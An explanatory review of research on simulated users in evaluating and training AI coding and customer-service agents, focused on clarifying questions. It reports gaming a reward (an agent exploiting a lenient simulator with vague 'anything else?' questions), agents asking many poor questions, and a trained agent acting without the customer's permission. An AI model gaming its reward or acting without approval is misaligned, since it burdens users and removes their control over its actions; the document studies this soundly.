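The researchers' own measures caught all ten faults, but this is less impressive because they designed the measures with such failures in mind. When half or fewer of the simulated users approved broken work, the scores for how closely a group of simulated users resembled real ones detected the problem no better than chance. Some of these scores improved when simulated users stopped too early, because the undamaged simulator sent more messages than real people did and ending its conversations sooner made their length more realistic.

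Zhou, Hsu and colleagues also compared six simulators on 351 real sessions, and none was best at everything. The SimulatorArena simulator produced the ranking of nine agents closest to the one based on real users' reactions. A simulator running on Claude Sonnet 5 best matched real users' overall behaviour. One running on GPT-5.6 Terra was the most faithful to individual users' goals, requirements and manner, but it wrote messages containing code 3.46 times as often as real users did.

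### Sounding human and answering wrongly

Two examples from that study show that a simulated user's reply can sound plausible but be wrong. A user had asked for a YouTube channel package with a logo and a banner. The agent produced both images in one replay, but in another it supplied only text prompts for making them with a different tool, and its workspace was empty. The simulated user called both packages "perfect". Real people often write "perfect", so an annotator could not spot the mistake from the wording alone and would have to know what the user had asked for and check whether the files existed.

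In the second example, a user wanted an overlay for a computer game. The real user described the symptom: "yea dude its just like not updating". The simulated user, running on Terra, named the faulty property in the code and the function calls to change. The real user was not an experienced developer and had complained earlier about having to edit files at all, but an annotator could reasonably think an experienced developer wrote the simulated message.

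The design of the simulators makes this kind of help likely. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues' simulator receives the text of the project's files and summaries of any errors. The simulated user in SWE-WhatIf reads every command the agent runs and its result, which a real user may only skim. A language model with this information can diagnose a fault that the programmer never looked for, and an agent given that diagnosis will appear more capable than it is.

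The opposite mistake, approving bad work, may not affect a benchmark's pass rate if hidden tests decide the score, because bad work still fails them. But it does affect measures of how much correction an agent needs. In the caching example, if the agent caches the login check and the simulated programmer replies "nice, thanks", the agent appears to have needed no correction even though it made a serious mistake.

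### Replies to questions

All these studies compare users' messages in general, and none reports separate figures for replies to an agent's clarifying questions. Despite its name, the "clarification" dimension in the customer-service study counts the customer's own questions and expressions of doubt, not their answers. One measure used by Zhou, Hsu and colleagues compares how much of the information in a conversation comes from the user and how much from the agent. This is more relevant, but it doesn't separate answers from details the user volunteered.

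Some of the coding simulators are also poorly suited to studying clarifying questions. The list of actions for SWE-Together's simulator doesn't include answering a question, so an answer has to count as another action, such as a redirection. If the simulator stays silent, the software tells the agent to continue. An agent that has just asked how long to cache a record could easily take this as permission to choose the duration itself. The terse colleague reveals its requirements one at a time, so the agent can learn a requirement without asking a good question about it.

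Replays are least informative about the new questions that a better agent would ask, because those questions will be about things the recorded user never discussed. SWE-WhatIf has no evidence of what that user would have said, and its simulated user doesn't react to anything the recording doesn't cover.

The best example of real and simulated users answering the same question comes from customer service. In one task, the agent asked for the customer's name, postcode and, if they had it, order number. The human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273" without mentioning the order number, and when later asked to identify the order, replied, "I am not sure". GPT-4o, simulating the customer, gave the same name and postcode in full sentences and added that it didn't remember the order number. The conversation took eight turns with the human and three with GPT-4o.

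Zhou, Sun and colleagues chose this example to illustrate the gap, so it doesn't indicate how common such answers are. But like the short commands in the Copilot study, it shows that brief messages aren't necessarily vague. The participant's first reply gave the agent everything it strictly needed in three words, although a later four-word reply had no information it could use. The share of very short messages, 29%, is therefore not a reliable estimate of how many answers were unhelpful.

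After each conversation in the customer-service study, participants rated whether the agent had asked too many questions and how much effort answering took. GPT-5.1 filled in the same survey and generally rated the quality of the interaction higher than people did. Its overall rating of the agent was too high by 18% of the scale, and its rating of how human the agent seemed was too high by 55% of the scale. A simulated programmer's report that the questions were no trouble is therefore weak evidence that a real programmer would agree.

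## What an assistant learns when every question is answered

Researchers also use simulated programmers to train assistants. An unrealistic simulator then affects how the assistant behaves with everyone who later uses it, as well as its benchmark score. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score. With a simulated user, it works roughly like this:

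1. As in the benchmarks, the assistant gets a shortened request and the simulator gets the stored specification.
2. The assistant attempts the same request several times. In some attempts it asks questions, which the simulator answers, and in others it guesses.
3. Software scores each attempt, for example by running hidden tests. This score is the task reward.
4. The training software adjusts the model so that what it wrote in above-average attempts becomes more likely.
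5. The cycle repeats with other requests.

Suppose an assistant makes three attempts at the caching request. In the first, it guesses an expiry time of one hour and fails the tests. In the second, it asks about expiry, is told five minutes, and passes. In the third, it asks about expiry along with five questions that make no difference to the program, and also passes. Both successful attempts earn the same task reward, so training on that reward encourages them equally and does not discourage the five pointless questions.

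### When asking pays

The earlier inequality compared the minutes a question costs with the minutes it saves. For training, it is more useful to compare success rates:

- *s₀* is the success rate when the assistant guesses.
- *s₁* is the success rate when it has the missing facts.
- *p* is the chance that the reply supplies those facts (called *r* earlier).
- *q* is now the chance that the question makes the user give up, not the chance of a wrong guess.
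- *c* is the cost of the question, in the same units as success.

If a user who gives up counts as a failure, and a useless reply leaves the assistant guessing, asking pays when

(1 − *q*)[*p* × *s₁* + (1 − *p*) × *s₀*] − *c* > *s₀*.

*Asking What Matters* provides realistic success rates. Its agent solved 23.7% of shortened GitHub issues from SWE-bench and 43.8% of the full versions. The values of *p*, *q* and *c* below are illustrative because the studies of real programmers don't measure them. The table shows how many percentage points asking gains or loses when *c* is zero.

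| Chance that the reply helps (*p*) | Nobody gives up (*q* = 0) | 10% give up | 20% give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +20.1 | +15.7 | +11.3 |
| 0.6 | +12.1 | +8.5 | +4.9 |
| 0.3 | +6.0 | +3.1 | +0.1 |
| 0.1 | +2.0 | −0.6 | −3.1 |

With a cooperative simulator, the gain is 20.1 points. If only 30% of replies help and 10% of users give up, the gain falls to about 3 points, and a question isn't worth asking if its drawbacks outweigh that gain. If the share of helpful replies stays at 30%, the gain disappears when about 20% of users give up.

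Giving up matters so much because it also loses the tasks that the assistant would have solved by guessing, and an assistant that guesses well loses more of them. With GPT-5's success rates from King and Flanigan's test (44% without replies, 58% with them) and *p* at 0.3, asking no longer raises the overall success rate once about 9% of users give up.

The formula counts everyone who gives up as a failure, which is probably too pessimistic because a programmer who dismisses a question may still accept a good guess. It also assumes that one helpful reply fills every gap, which is too optimistic. The value of *p* depends on the question, and a good training method should raise it.

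Training strengthens whatever behavior worked with a simulator that answers every question, even though the assistant doesn't calculate what will work. The assistant may keep behaving that way with people who answer less often or lose patience.

### A price on each question

Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, penalized some questions. Their method, PPP, rewards an agent for completing the task, for asking questions that are easy to answer, and for respecting the user's preferences. They trained agents for coding and web research. The figures here are for coding, where the agent had to read a project and list the functions that needed to change, a narrower job than fixing a bug.

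GPT-5-Nano played the simulated user and had the full issue, which averaged 194 words. The agent usually received a vague version averaging 11 words. Each simulated user also had a preference, such as answering only multiple-choice questions or wanting no questions. The simulator sorted the agent's questions into three classes by how much effort they demanded. The examples in the table are invented.

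| Effort | Definition | Example for the caching request | Effect on the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | The full issue contains the answer | "How long may a record be served?" | +0.05 for the session if all questions are low-effort |
| Medium | The full issue doesn't contain the answer, and the user says they don't know | "Which eviction policy do you want?" | −0.1 per question |
| High | The user would have to do extra work, such as reading the code | "Which functions call the lookup?" | −0.5 per question |

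In the inequality, *c* is 0.1 for a medium-effort question and 0.5 for a high-effort one. A perfect result on the task earns 1, so a single high-effort question cancels half of it. A low-effort question can earn a small bonus.

Sun and colleagues trained versions of the agent with some of the rewards removed. The task score in the next table is F1, which penalizes both missed functions and wrongly listed ones. The interaction score is the percentage of sessions that demanded only low effort from the user. A session also fails on this measure if the agent answers a vague request wrongly without asking anything, so the score can rise because the agent asks better questions or because it asks more often.

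| Version of the agent | Task score | Interaction score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.59 | 43.70 |
| Task reward alone | 56.77 | 42.45 |
| Task and preference rewards | 53.35 | 37.75 |
| Task and effort rewards | 55.48 | 87.15 |
| All three rewards | 56.26 | 75.55 |

Training on the task reward alone made the agent much better at finding functions but did not improve its interactions. Its interaction score fell from 43.70 to 42.45, which is too small a change to show that the interactions got worse. Training with all three rewards, which also discouraged troublesome questions, raised the interaction score by about 32 points, and the task score was only half a point lower than with the task reward alone.

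Sun and colleagues suggest that agents trained without the effort reward ask many poor questions, which can interfere with the task. Their results only partly support this. Removing the effort reward from the full method lowered the task score by about three points, but the agent trained on the task reward alone had the highest task score.

Their preliminary experiments give the most direct evidence in coding that an agent asks too much when asking carries no penalty. With no bonus or penalties for effort, the agent asked 4.65 questions on average, and only 51% of them were good by the researchers' measure. Penalties reduced this to 0.81 questions, 90% of them good. Adding the bonus brought it to 1.10 questions, 93% of them good. The penalties also removed some good questions. Even with the bonus, the average number of good questions was 1.02, down from 2.39.

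The effort classes depend on what the stored specification contains, which is only a rough guide to effort because a real programmer may not have formed all the preferences recorded there. A generic question such as "Can you tell me more?" could also count as low-effort, because the full issue contains plenty of material for an answer.

The interaction score also depends on which model plays the user. The same trained agent scored 74.85 with GPT-4o and 89.45 with GPT-5, while its task score varied by less than four points across the simulators. A test with 33 people, covered later, gives a better idea of how much effort the questions take.

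### Twelve vague requests for every complete one

The mix of requests in training could encourage an assistant to ask too often. In PPP's training, 12 of every 13 prompts were vague, so an agent that always asked a question would have been right to ask about 92% of the time. Programmers who usually give enough detail would find that habit tiresome.

Sun and colleagues have evidence that the agent learned to ask mainly when a request was vague. On the function-finding task, it first asked questions in half of the sessions with vague requests and later in all of them, but it still rarely asked when the request was complete. In web research, the rate for vague requests rose from 51% to 85%, and the agent again asked few questions about complete ones.

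The habit also carried over to a harder coding task, fixing the bugs in 100 vaguely described issues. The agent asked an average of 1.8 questions, up from 0.1 before training, and its success rate rose from 29% to about 36%. On complete versions of the same issues, its success rate fell from 55.8% to about 53%, but a difference of about three issues is weak evidence that the training did any harm.

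The test of selectivity was fairly easy, though, because an agent can tell an 11-word request from a 194-word one by length alone, without working out what is missing. A programmer might write 200 words about the caching feature and still forget to say what should happen when the cache fails. Another might type "rename getUser to fetchUser", which is short but complete. An agent that had learned to treat short requests as vague would get both wrong.

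### "Anything else?"

Training can also teach an agent to exploit a simulator's quirks. The clearest example comes from customer service, not coding. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) used the retail and airline tasks in τ-bench and trained a small model to monitor the main agent's progress and decide whether to ask the customer a question.

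Their reward measures how much an answer reveals about the customer's stored goal. A language model estimates the probability of the goal's text before and after seeing the question and answer. If the goal is *L* tokens long, the reward is

(1/*L*) × [log *P*(goal | conversation, question, answer) − log *P*(goal | conversation)].

In one example, a customer wanted to exchange a pair of trainers and pay with a gift card. When asked about payment, the simulated customer gave the gift card number, and the average log probability rose from −3.26 to −2.62, giving a reward of 0.65. Asking the customer to confirm which shoes they wanted revealed nothing new and received a reward of −0.05.

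This seems like a sensible way to reward useful questions, but a question affects the reward mainly through the answer it gets. τ-bench's standard simulator has instructions to reveal information gradually, and it answered questions such as "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?" by disclosing the next part of the goal. In preliminary experiments, the model quickly learned to keep asking vague questions like this. Doing so earned high rewards in training, but it made conversations unnatural and repetitive and failed in more complex situations that called for precise questions.

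This is an example of reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to earn reward without doing what its designers intended. Deng and colleagues dealt with it by using a stricter simulated customer during training. The customer revealed details only in response to specific, relevant questions, and answered vague ones with "No, that's all" or "Just do what I asked".

After training with the strict simulator, the model asked an average of 1.3 questions per task, down from 4.2. The main agent succeeded in 17.8% of tasks when the trained model asked the questions, 14.9% when the untrained model did, and 15.4% when nobody asked any. The researchers used the standard, more helpful simulator for these tests. They don't give figures for the runs that went wrong, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from changing the simulator.

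A helpful simulator can also make a long series of specific questions look worthwhile. When Deng and colleagues forced the model to ask more often, success rose as they raised the limit from 6 to 16 questions per task, then levelled off or fell. A real customer returning shoes might well lose patience long before reaching that limit.

The strict simulator prevents the exploit, but it is also unrealistic, because it replies "No, that's all" when it still has requirements to reveal. Some people do reply like that, but others remember something important when asked an open question. For example, a programmer asked "Is there anything else I should know?" about the caching request might say, "Yes, the login check must never use a cached permission," which the assistant may not have known enough to ask about directly. The model learns that open questions nearly always work if it trains with the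 lenient simulator, or that they hardly ever work if it trains with the strict one, and neither lesson is based on evidence about how people respond.

### Assistants that did not over-ask

A simulator that answers every question doesn't always produce an assistant that asks too many. In *Pareto-Dominant Clarification*, Rajput and Vogelstein (2026) trained a small coding model on short Python exercises from which earlier researchers had removed or distorted details. GPT-4o-mini answered the model's questions using the complete exercise. It also counted each question separately, so the model couldn't get around the question limit by putting several in one message.

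The researchers set a limit on the average number of questions per exercise. During training, a penalty on questions rose while the assistant was over the limit and fell while it was under. The table gives results on 417 exercises that the assistant hadn't seen, with two training runs at each limit. The last column shows the average share of an exercise's tests that the program passed.

| Limit on average questions | Questions asked | Tests passed |
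|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.86 | 69.0% |
| 0.5 | About 0.45 | 68.3% and 71.9% |
| 0.75 | 0.72 and 0.78 | 74.8% and 76.1% |
| 1 | 0.86 and 1.07 | 77.8% and 76.4% |

Raising the limit to 1.5 or 2 brought no further improvement. At those limits the penalty stayed at about zero throughout training, yet the assistant still kept within them. This is good evidence that an assistant doesn't always ask endless questions when asking carries almost no penalty.

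This answer is incomplete, partly because the exercises had at most three deliberate faults, which left little to ask about. Training was short, at 80 rounds on 303 exercises, and discouraged large departures from the model's original behaviour. Because every exercise had something wrong with it, the experiment could not show whether the assistant would ask needless questions when a request was already clear.

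One exercise shows how much a single broad question can get from a stored specification. The request broke off after "You need to return the sum of squared". The untrained model asked what to do with an empty list, learned nothing useful, and failed. The trained model asked what the task was, and the simulator explained that the program should round each number up, square it, and add the results. That was a sensible question to ask about half a sentence, but a programmer who thought the request was already clear might reply with only a few more words rather than the whole specification.

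Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that training can also make assistants ask too few questions. Their assistants answered questions about financial tables and other texts, not programming. A simulated user, given the intended meaning of the original question, supplied only the detail requested and pushed back if the assistant was vague. The researchers added 0.3 to the reward when the assistant asked for clarification of an ambiguous question, and subtracted 0.3 when it didn't or when it asked for clarification of a clear one.

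When trained with this reward and another for informative questions, the assistant asked for clarification on 87% of ambiguous questions and 26% of clear ones. With neither reward, it asked on only 9% and 4%, even though the simulator would still have answered. This is probably because training can only strengthen behaviour that the model tries, and this model never asked for clarification before reinforcement learning began and rarely did so during it.

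The assistant also learned to ask less often when the answers were worse. Li and colleagues repeated the training with two smaller models as the simulated user. The larger one's answers matched the intended meaning in all eight cases checked by hand, and the assistant trained with it sought clarification on 86% of ambiguous questions. The smaller one answered correctly in only one of the eight cases, and the rate fell to 46%. This fits the inequality, since a lower *p* makes asking less worthwhile. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their main simulator is cooperative and that they haven't tested the assistant with human replies.

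These results suggest that the outcome depends on how often the model asked questions before training, how many gaps the requests have, and how much the reward penalizes each question. A developer can't assume that training with a cooperative simulator will make an assistant ask too many questions or that it will teach restraint.

### From simulated users to real programmers

The experiments show that agents can exploit a compliant simulator. Deng and colleagues observed this directly in customer service, and the coding agent that asked 4.65 questions, about half of them poor, shows a milder form of the problem. None of these training results establishes that real programmers will dislike the resulting assistant.

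One experiment with people makes the concern more plausible. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained several copies of a small general-purpose assistant, changing only the simulated user. One simulator was a language model instructed to play a user. Another was the same model after further training on messages real people had sent to chatbots.

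The assistant trained with the role-playing simulator earned higher rewards during training, but people didn't prefer it to the untrained assistant. In a study with 283 participants, it won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained assistant (margin of error 4.2 points), while the assistant trained with the simulator based on real messages won 58.1%.

This is weaker evidence about coding, and about clarifying questions in particular. The participants judged general conversations, and the reward covered the overall quality of the assistant's responses, not just its questions. On a separate benchmark of requests from real users, the two trained assistants differed most in creative writing and did not differ significantly in coding and debugging. Suh and colleagues suggest that success in coding depends more on solving the problem than on the interaction. The benchmark can't settle how useful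 clarifying questions are, because it scores only the assistant's next response in a fixed conversation, and nobody answers its questions.

Programmers might also welcome more questions. Current agents may ask too rarely on complex tasks, and training with a cooperative simulator could fix that, even if it overcorrects somewhat. Someone who has poorly described an important feature might be happy to answer four or five questions before the agent starts. However, some developers in Tang and colleagues' logs complained about unwanted requests for confirmation, and training without a penalty for questions gives an agent no reason to learn when to stop.

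## Training with users who are impatient, incomplete or unable to answer

Sun and colleagues penalized an assistant for troublesome questions to discourage them. Another approach is to train the assistant with a simulated user who is less than ideal. Three papers from 2026 describe this approach. In the first, the user can't answer everything; in the second, the user stops answering after a while; and in the third, the user's replies only partly reach the assistant. Only the first paper is about programming. Only the second also tested its assistant with real people, who were describing pictures.

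### Rewarding questions the user can answer

*Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) introduces CLARITI, a small model that only writes questions. It reads a shortened bug report and asks all its questions in one message. GPT-5, playing the user, answers from the full report, and a separate coding agent then tries to fix the bug. The coding agent is the same in every test, so any difference in success should come from the questions.

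The researchers first estimated which kinds of missing information most reduce the agent's success. GPT-5 labelled six kinds of information in 500 GitHub issues and rewrote each issue three times, leaving out different kinds each time. The agent attempted 700 of the rewritten issues without asking questions. The researchers then trained statistical models to predict its success from the kinds of information present, and calculated a Shapley value for each kind, which is its average contribution to the prediction over every order in which the kinds could be added. The table shows the resulting weights, scaled to add up to 1.

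| Kind of information | Example of what may be missing | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Error information | The error message | 0.34 |
| Implementation details | Which functions to change | 0.18 |
| Version and environment | The Python version | 0.16 |
| Steps to reproduce the fault | The command that triggers it | 0.14 |
| Expected behaviour | The correct return value | 0.11 |
| External references | The linked documentation | 0.07 |

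The confidence intervals for these weights overlap, so the researchers treat their order as an indicative trend. The prediction models were right more than 80% of the time, but always predicting failure would have been nearly as accurate, because the agent failed on 76% of these issues.

The paper also contradicts itself about what people leave out. In a sample of 112 poorly specified issues, its table shows error information missing from 65% and expected behaviour from 33%, but the text reverses these figures. The paper argues that people most often omit information of only moderate use to the agent, but if the table is right, they most often omit error information, which is the most useful kind.

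To study answerability, the researchers had GPT-5 and a smaller version, GPT-5 nano, write questions about the shortened issues. A question counted as answerable if the full issue contained the answer and the shortened one didn't. Answerable questions tended to ask for something specific that the user could see or share. In one of the paper's examples, "Which Python version?" is answerable but "What is the optimal version?" is not. Another unanswerable example, "What is the middleware execution order?", asks about the program's internals.

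The researchers acknowledge that the full issue is only a proxy for what a person knows. If the issue doesn't mention the Python version, a question about the version counts as unanswerable, although most programmers could check in seconds. The proxy also ignores how much effort an answer takes. The paper's answerable examples include a request for a ten-line script that demonstrates the fault, which could easily take half an hour to write.

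### How CLARITI learned to ask

CLARITI is based on Qwen3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. It first learned from 3,000 example sets of questions, but it still asked about details already in the issue and reused generic questions. The researchers then used reinforcement learning on another 1,000 issues. They scored each set of questions in four stages:

1. Non-redundancy is the share of questions that the shortened issue doesn't already answer.
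2. Diversity is the share that don't resemble the model's other questions, including recent ones about other issues.
3. Answerability is the share that the full issue can answer.
4. Relevance is the average weight of the kinds of information requested.

The reward is the average of the four scores, and a set that fails one stage scores zero on the later ones. This order keeps the model from being rewarded for asking about information it already has. Suppose the shortened issue includes the fact that a build fails with exit code 1, and the model asks which exit code the build returns. A check on answerability alone would reward this useless question because the full issue contains the answer, but the first stage rejects it.

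The reward does not depend on whether the agent fixes the bug, because running the agent on every set of questions would take too much computation. It also has no penalty per question, but all four scores are averages, so adding a weak question usually lowers the reward.

The table gives the results on 250 issues.

| Source of the questions | Issues resolved | Questions per issue | Answerable questions |
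|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4% | 0 | – |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 | 34% |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 37% |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 | 37% |
| Full issue provided | 41.6% | – | – |

CLARITI leads GPT-5 by only three issues, so the two perform about equally in practice. CLARITI asks 41% fewer questions, which is still useful because somebody has to read them. But by the paper's measure, nearly two-thirds of each model's questions had no answer in the full issue, leaving roughly 1.1 answerable questions per issue for CLARITI and 1.9 for GPT-5.

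CLARITI therefore seems to have gained more from asking about the right things than from asking answerable questions. About 26% of its questions were about error information, compared with 10% of GPT-5's. For an issue about unwanted spaces in a PDF, CLARITI asked for screenshots of the correct and incorrect output, an example that reproduced the fault, and the software versions, all of which counted as answerable. GPT-5 asked, among other things, whether the spaces were explicit or came from the typesetting program's flexible spacing, which a typical user wouldn't know. On another issue, GPT-5 asked only unanswerable questions and CLARITI asked none.

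Vijayvargiya and colleagues also trained versions of the agent without some of the rewards. The agent resolved 32.0% of issues when trained without the relevance reward, but only 24.4% without the answerability reward, barely more than when it asked no questions. They conclude that unanswerable questions harm the agent by filling its instructions with useless text.

That explanation doesn't fit all the figures. Removing the answerability reward lowered the share of answerable questions only from 37% to 34%. GPT-5 nano's questions were also answerable 34% of the time, yet they helped the agent resolve 29.6% of issues. Before reinforcement learning, 38% of CLARITI's questions were answerable, but the agent resolved only 24.2% of issues, perhaps because CLARITI asked just 1.5 questions per issue. The answerability reward may have improved the questions in a way this score doesn't capture. The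 paper gives only one result for each version, so chance differences between training runs could also have contributed.

### Users who run out of patience

CLARITI's simulated user can't answer some questions but never loses patience. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) studies a user who may stop answering. Its assistant, also based on Qwen3 8B, writes descriptions for an image generator.

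The researchers started with detailed descriptions of photographs and hid 1 to 15 details from each. One shortened request described a yellow caution sign but left out the black horse and buggy on it. The assistant questioned a simulated user who had the full description, then wrote its own description. Its reward was the share of hidden details that this description included.

They trained one assistant with a patient user, who answered one question for every hidden detail, and another with an impatient user. If the question limit is *B*, the chance that the impatient user answers at most *b* questions is

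(*b* / *B*)^1.5.

With a limit of ten questions, this user has a 35% chance of stopping within five and about a 15% chance of answering all ten.

The researchers tested both assistants with both kinds of user on 78 new images. In some tests the assistant had to ask questions until it reached the limit, and in others it could stop earlier. The table shows the average share of hidden details recovered.

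| Test condition | Trained with patient users | Trained with impatient users |
|---|---|---|
| Patient user, assistant must keep asking | 78.2% | 76.4% |
| Impatient user, assistant must keep asking | 69.1% | 65.9% |
| Impatient user, assistant may stop | 61.9% | 57.7% |

The untrained assistant recovered 27.7% in the first condition, so both kinds of training helped a lot. Training with impatient users had no clear advantage, even when the test user was also impatient. The researchers had expected impatient users to teach the assistant to ask its most valuable questions first.

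One possible reason is that the simulated user's patience did not depend on the questions. The researchers set the stopping point before the conversation began, so a long, irrelevant question was no more likely to end it than a short, useful one. The user also never abandoned the task, so if the questions ended early, the assistant still wrote a description and received credit for whatever it had learned. In the earlier inequality for when asking is worthwhile, a user who gives up counts as a failure, which is a much harsher penalty.

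The assistants also had to ask a question at every turn during training, so they got no practice in deciding when to stop. When they could choose, both stopped too early. The test images had about 8.6 hidden details on average, but with a patient user, the patient-trained assistant asked about 6.7 questions and the impatient-trained one about 3.8. Impatient training may therefore have reduced the number of questions without improving their quality.

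### An audit of the simulator's answers

An assistant can also do well by exploiting a simulator that reveals too much, as Deng and colleagues found in customer service. Pranav M R and colleagues looked for this by having a language model check 667 of the simulator's answers to each trained assistant, all from the condition in which a patient user answered every question.

| What the audit found | Assistant trained with patient users | Assistant trained with impatient users |
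|---|---|---|
| Average number of hidden details an answer revealed | 1.06 | 0.74 |
| Share of answers that revealed at least two | 31% | 20% |
| Revealed details that the assistant hadn't asked about | 1% | 3% |
| Answers that deflected the question | 5% | 15% |
| Answers that expressed no preference | 15% | 17% |

The simulator almost never gave details unrelated to the question, so the researchers conclude that the assistants mostly got their results by asking for what they needed. This is good evidence that the assistants did not rely on the crudest exploit, which is to keep asking "anything else?"

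The audit is less reassuring about broad questions. The simulator was instructed to give one detail at a time, but nearly a third of its answers to the patient-trained assistant contained at least two. The assistant had asked for most of the revealed details only by topic, such as asking about the sign without naming a property. Its questions were also more than 20 words longer after training. A limit on the number of questions gives an assistant a reason to put more into each one, as Rajput and Vogelstein anticipated. The audit didn't cover the untrained assistant, so it can't show whether training made this more common.

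People nevertheless got better results from the assistant trained with patient users than from the untrained one. In each of 456 rounds, one of 76 participants tried to recreate a photograph by writing a request and answering up to 15 questions, and could stop at any time. With the trained assistant, participants' images were closer to the photographs, they answered an average of 2.8 questions per round instead of 4.9, and rounds took about 440 seconds instead of 534. But the questions and answers were longer, so participants read and wrote more words in total.

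These people stopped long before the patient simulator would have, and the training still helped them. They also gave fewer answers to the better assistant, which a fixed level of patience can't explain. The researchers suggest that people stop once they feel they have said enough. But the participants could look at the photograph throughout, so they could answer nearly every question about it. A programmer deciding how stale a cached record may be has nothing similar to consult. The researchers did not test the assistant trained with the impatient simulator on people.

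### Replies with sentences missing

*Not Every User Says It All* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained agents for retail customer service and travel booking. The simulated user gives complete answers, but the software replaces some sentences with "inaudible" before the agent sees them. Suppose a programmer replies, "Five minutes is fine. If the cache is down, read from the database." The agent might receive only the first sentence, followed by "inaudible."

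Each sentence the simulated user sent after the opening message had a fixed chance, up to 40%, of not reaching the agent. The user wasn't told which sentences were lost, but would repeat them if asked. The table shows success rates for Qwen3.5-4B, the larger of two models, after ordinary reinforcement learning.

| Training user | Retail, complete replies | Retail, 40% lost | Booking, complete replies | Booking, 40% lost |
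|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.7% | 32.0% | 77.3% | 69.0% |
| Complete replies | 53.9% | 41.2% | 85.5% | 74.6% |
| 40% of sentences lost | 47.1% | 39.2% | 85.9% | 74.8% |

Training with incomplete replies didn't make the agent better at handling them. In retail, the agent trained this way also did worse when replies were complete. Mixing users who gave complete replies with users who gave incomplete ones, or gradually increasing how much information was missing, brought no improvement beyond the normal variation between runs.

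Asking more often didn't help either. When the researchers warned the booking agent that replies might be incomplete, it asked about five times as often when part of a reply was missing, but its success rate changed by less than two percentage points. They also replayed 150 conversations from points where a sentence had gone missing. Restoring the reply raised the average reward by 11 points. Asking the user once to repeat it recovered 41% of that gain, but asking after every loss recovered only 12%. The 41% falls to about 25% among the 105 conversations that had lost a required booking detail.

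The researchers' training method, STAGPO, did better. Ordinary training gives every turn in a conversation the same credit, so asking about a missing date gets no more credit than repeating a failed search. With STAGPO, the agent writes down what the task needs, what is missing, and what it has tried. The training software compares turns from different attempts whose notes describe the same situation, and gives more credit to the turns that led to better results.

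The next table compares the two methods on booking tasks with 40% of sentences lost. All these agents first trained briefly on their own successful conversations.

| Model and method | Trained with complete replies | Trained with 40% lost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B, ordinary training | 67% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3.5-2B, STAGPO | 72.9% | 76.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, ordinary training | 80.6% | 77.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, STAGPO | 80.8% | 81.5% |

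STAGPO clearly helped the smaller model, and training with users who give incomplete replies may have added about four points to its result. For the larger model, ordinary training with complete replies came within a point of the best result. The training method therefore seems to matter more than whether the replies in training are complete, though each figure comes from a single run.

This is also a mild form of incompleteness. The agent can see from the marker that something is missing, but it gets no such sign when a programmer answers only half of a question. The user on the bad connection is still cooperative, since they know the answer and never mind repeating it.

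### Going ahead without a yes

Bao and colleagues also found that training with complete replies made the retail agent more likely to act without permission. When the customer's "yes" to a proposed action was missing, the untrained agent asked again 74% of the time and went ahead 18% of the time. The trained agent went ahead 78% of the time.

Training with the ideal user, rather than the incomplete one, produced this behaviour. The reward depended only on whether the final database was correct. If the simulated customer nearly always agrees, waiting for the answer rarely changes the score, so training does little to discourage the agent from going ahead without it. The paper doesn't report how often agents trained with incomplete replies went ahead, so it can't show whether such training prevents the problem.

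A coding agent trained only on hidden tests could learn the same habit, because the tests check the finished code but not whether the programmer approved deleting a table. This may be one cause of the unauthorised actions in Tang and colleagues' logs, although the logs aren't enough to confirm it.

### Asking too much and acting without asking

Training can thus push an assistant in opposite directions.

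| Behaviour | Simulated user in training | What the reward measured |
|---|---|---|
| Asked many poor questions (Sun and colleagues) | Answered from the full issue | Success at the task, with no charge for effort |
| Kept asking vague questions (Deng and colleagues) | Revealed more whenever asked | How much each answer revealed |
| Stopped with many details still missing (Pranav M R and colleagues) | Could stop answering at any point | Hidden details recovered |
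| Went ahead without a "yes" (Bao and colleagues) | Gave replies that always arrived | The final state of the database |

Some assistants asked too much and one acted without permission, and in both cases the user was cooperative. The behaviors probably differ because only some replies can change the result. Learning a missing requirement can turn a failure into a success, so training encourages questions about requirements. It also encourages the agent to skip asking for permission when the user always grants it, since the reply makes no difference. The same coding agent could therefore learn to ask five questions about a new cache and then delete the old one without waiting for approval.

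The reward has to penalize unnecessary questions to discourage them, as PPP's does. To learn to wait for permission, an agent needs a simulated user who sometimes refuses, and it has to lose reward if it goes ahead anyway. Making the user less patient or less complete doesn't directly address either problem.

An assistant can also weigh the burden of asking against the benefit without special training. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, which uses a language model to generate several things the user might want and how they might reply. REVOIR then compares the expected result of asking, minus a penalty for the question and answer, with the expected result of acting now. If the user can correct the work afterwards, it counts the value of that correction in favour of acting.

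The researchers tested REVOIR with simulated users on ambiguous factual questions and on cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk. On the cooking tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the preferences when given examples of other users. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. When a simulated user could correct its answers to the factual questions, REVOIR asked fewer clarifying questions and relied more on corrections.

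This approach suits the caching request fairly well. An agent can guess the expiry time if the programmer can change it with one message, but it should ask before caching permissions, where a wrong guess is more dangerous. But REVOIR chooses well only if it accurately estimates the user and the downsides of each option. It also looks only one step ahead, and the researchers have not tested it with real users.

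## Trained assistants tested with real programmers

Only one published study appears to have had programmers answer questions from a coding agent trained on simulated answers. For that study, Sun and colleagues recruited 33 people with programming experience through Prolific, a website for finding paid research participants. Most had been coding for more than three years and had already used an agent such as Claude Code or Cursor.

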